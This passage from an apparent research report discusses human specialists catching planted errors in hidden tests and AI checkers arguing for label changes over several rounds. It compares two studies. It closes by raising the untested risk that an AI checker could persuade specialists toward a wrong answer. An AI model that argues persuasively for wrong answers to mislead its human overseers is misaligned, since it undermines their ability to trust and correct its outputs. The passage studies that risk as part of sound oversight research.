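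The specialists were right on only 60.8% of the hidden tests, even though they knew the tests existed and that their full pay depended on passing them. A specialist who rejected every claim could have scored 80%.

The specialists in this study missed roughly 24% to 49% of the planted errors, if an error counts as caught whenever the specialist does not mark the claim as supported. Out of 100 hidden tests, 80 contain errors, and the specialists got about 39 wrong. At most 20 of those mistakes can be false alarms, because only 20 tests contain no error, so at least 19 of the 80 planted errors were missed. If none of the mistakes are false alarms, all 39 are misses.

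The researchers then tried a different way of making reference labels. An AI checker reviewed the claims, and whenever it disagreed with the current label, it had to submit evidence. The specialist compared the checker's argument with the existing one and decided whether to change the label. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 90.9%.

Differences between the two studies could explain why Huang and colleagues' specialists improved while Jain and colleagues' labellers gained little from seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts. Jain and colleagues used crowdworkers, and the AI was right on only 60.5% of the sentences they judged. Huang and colleagues' specialists looked at disputed claims again with two arguments to compare, and the later checkers were stronger. If those checkers were usually right, specialists could also have improved just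 by accepting their verdicts. The rise to 90.9% shows that the labels got better, but not how well specialists would resist a persuasive checker that was wrong. Measuring that would require hidden tests on which the checker argues for the wrong answer.
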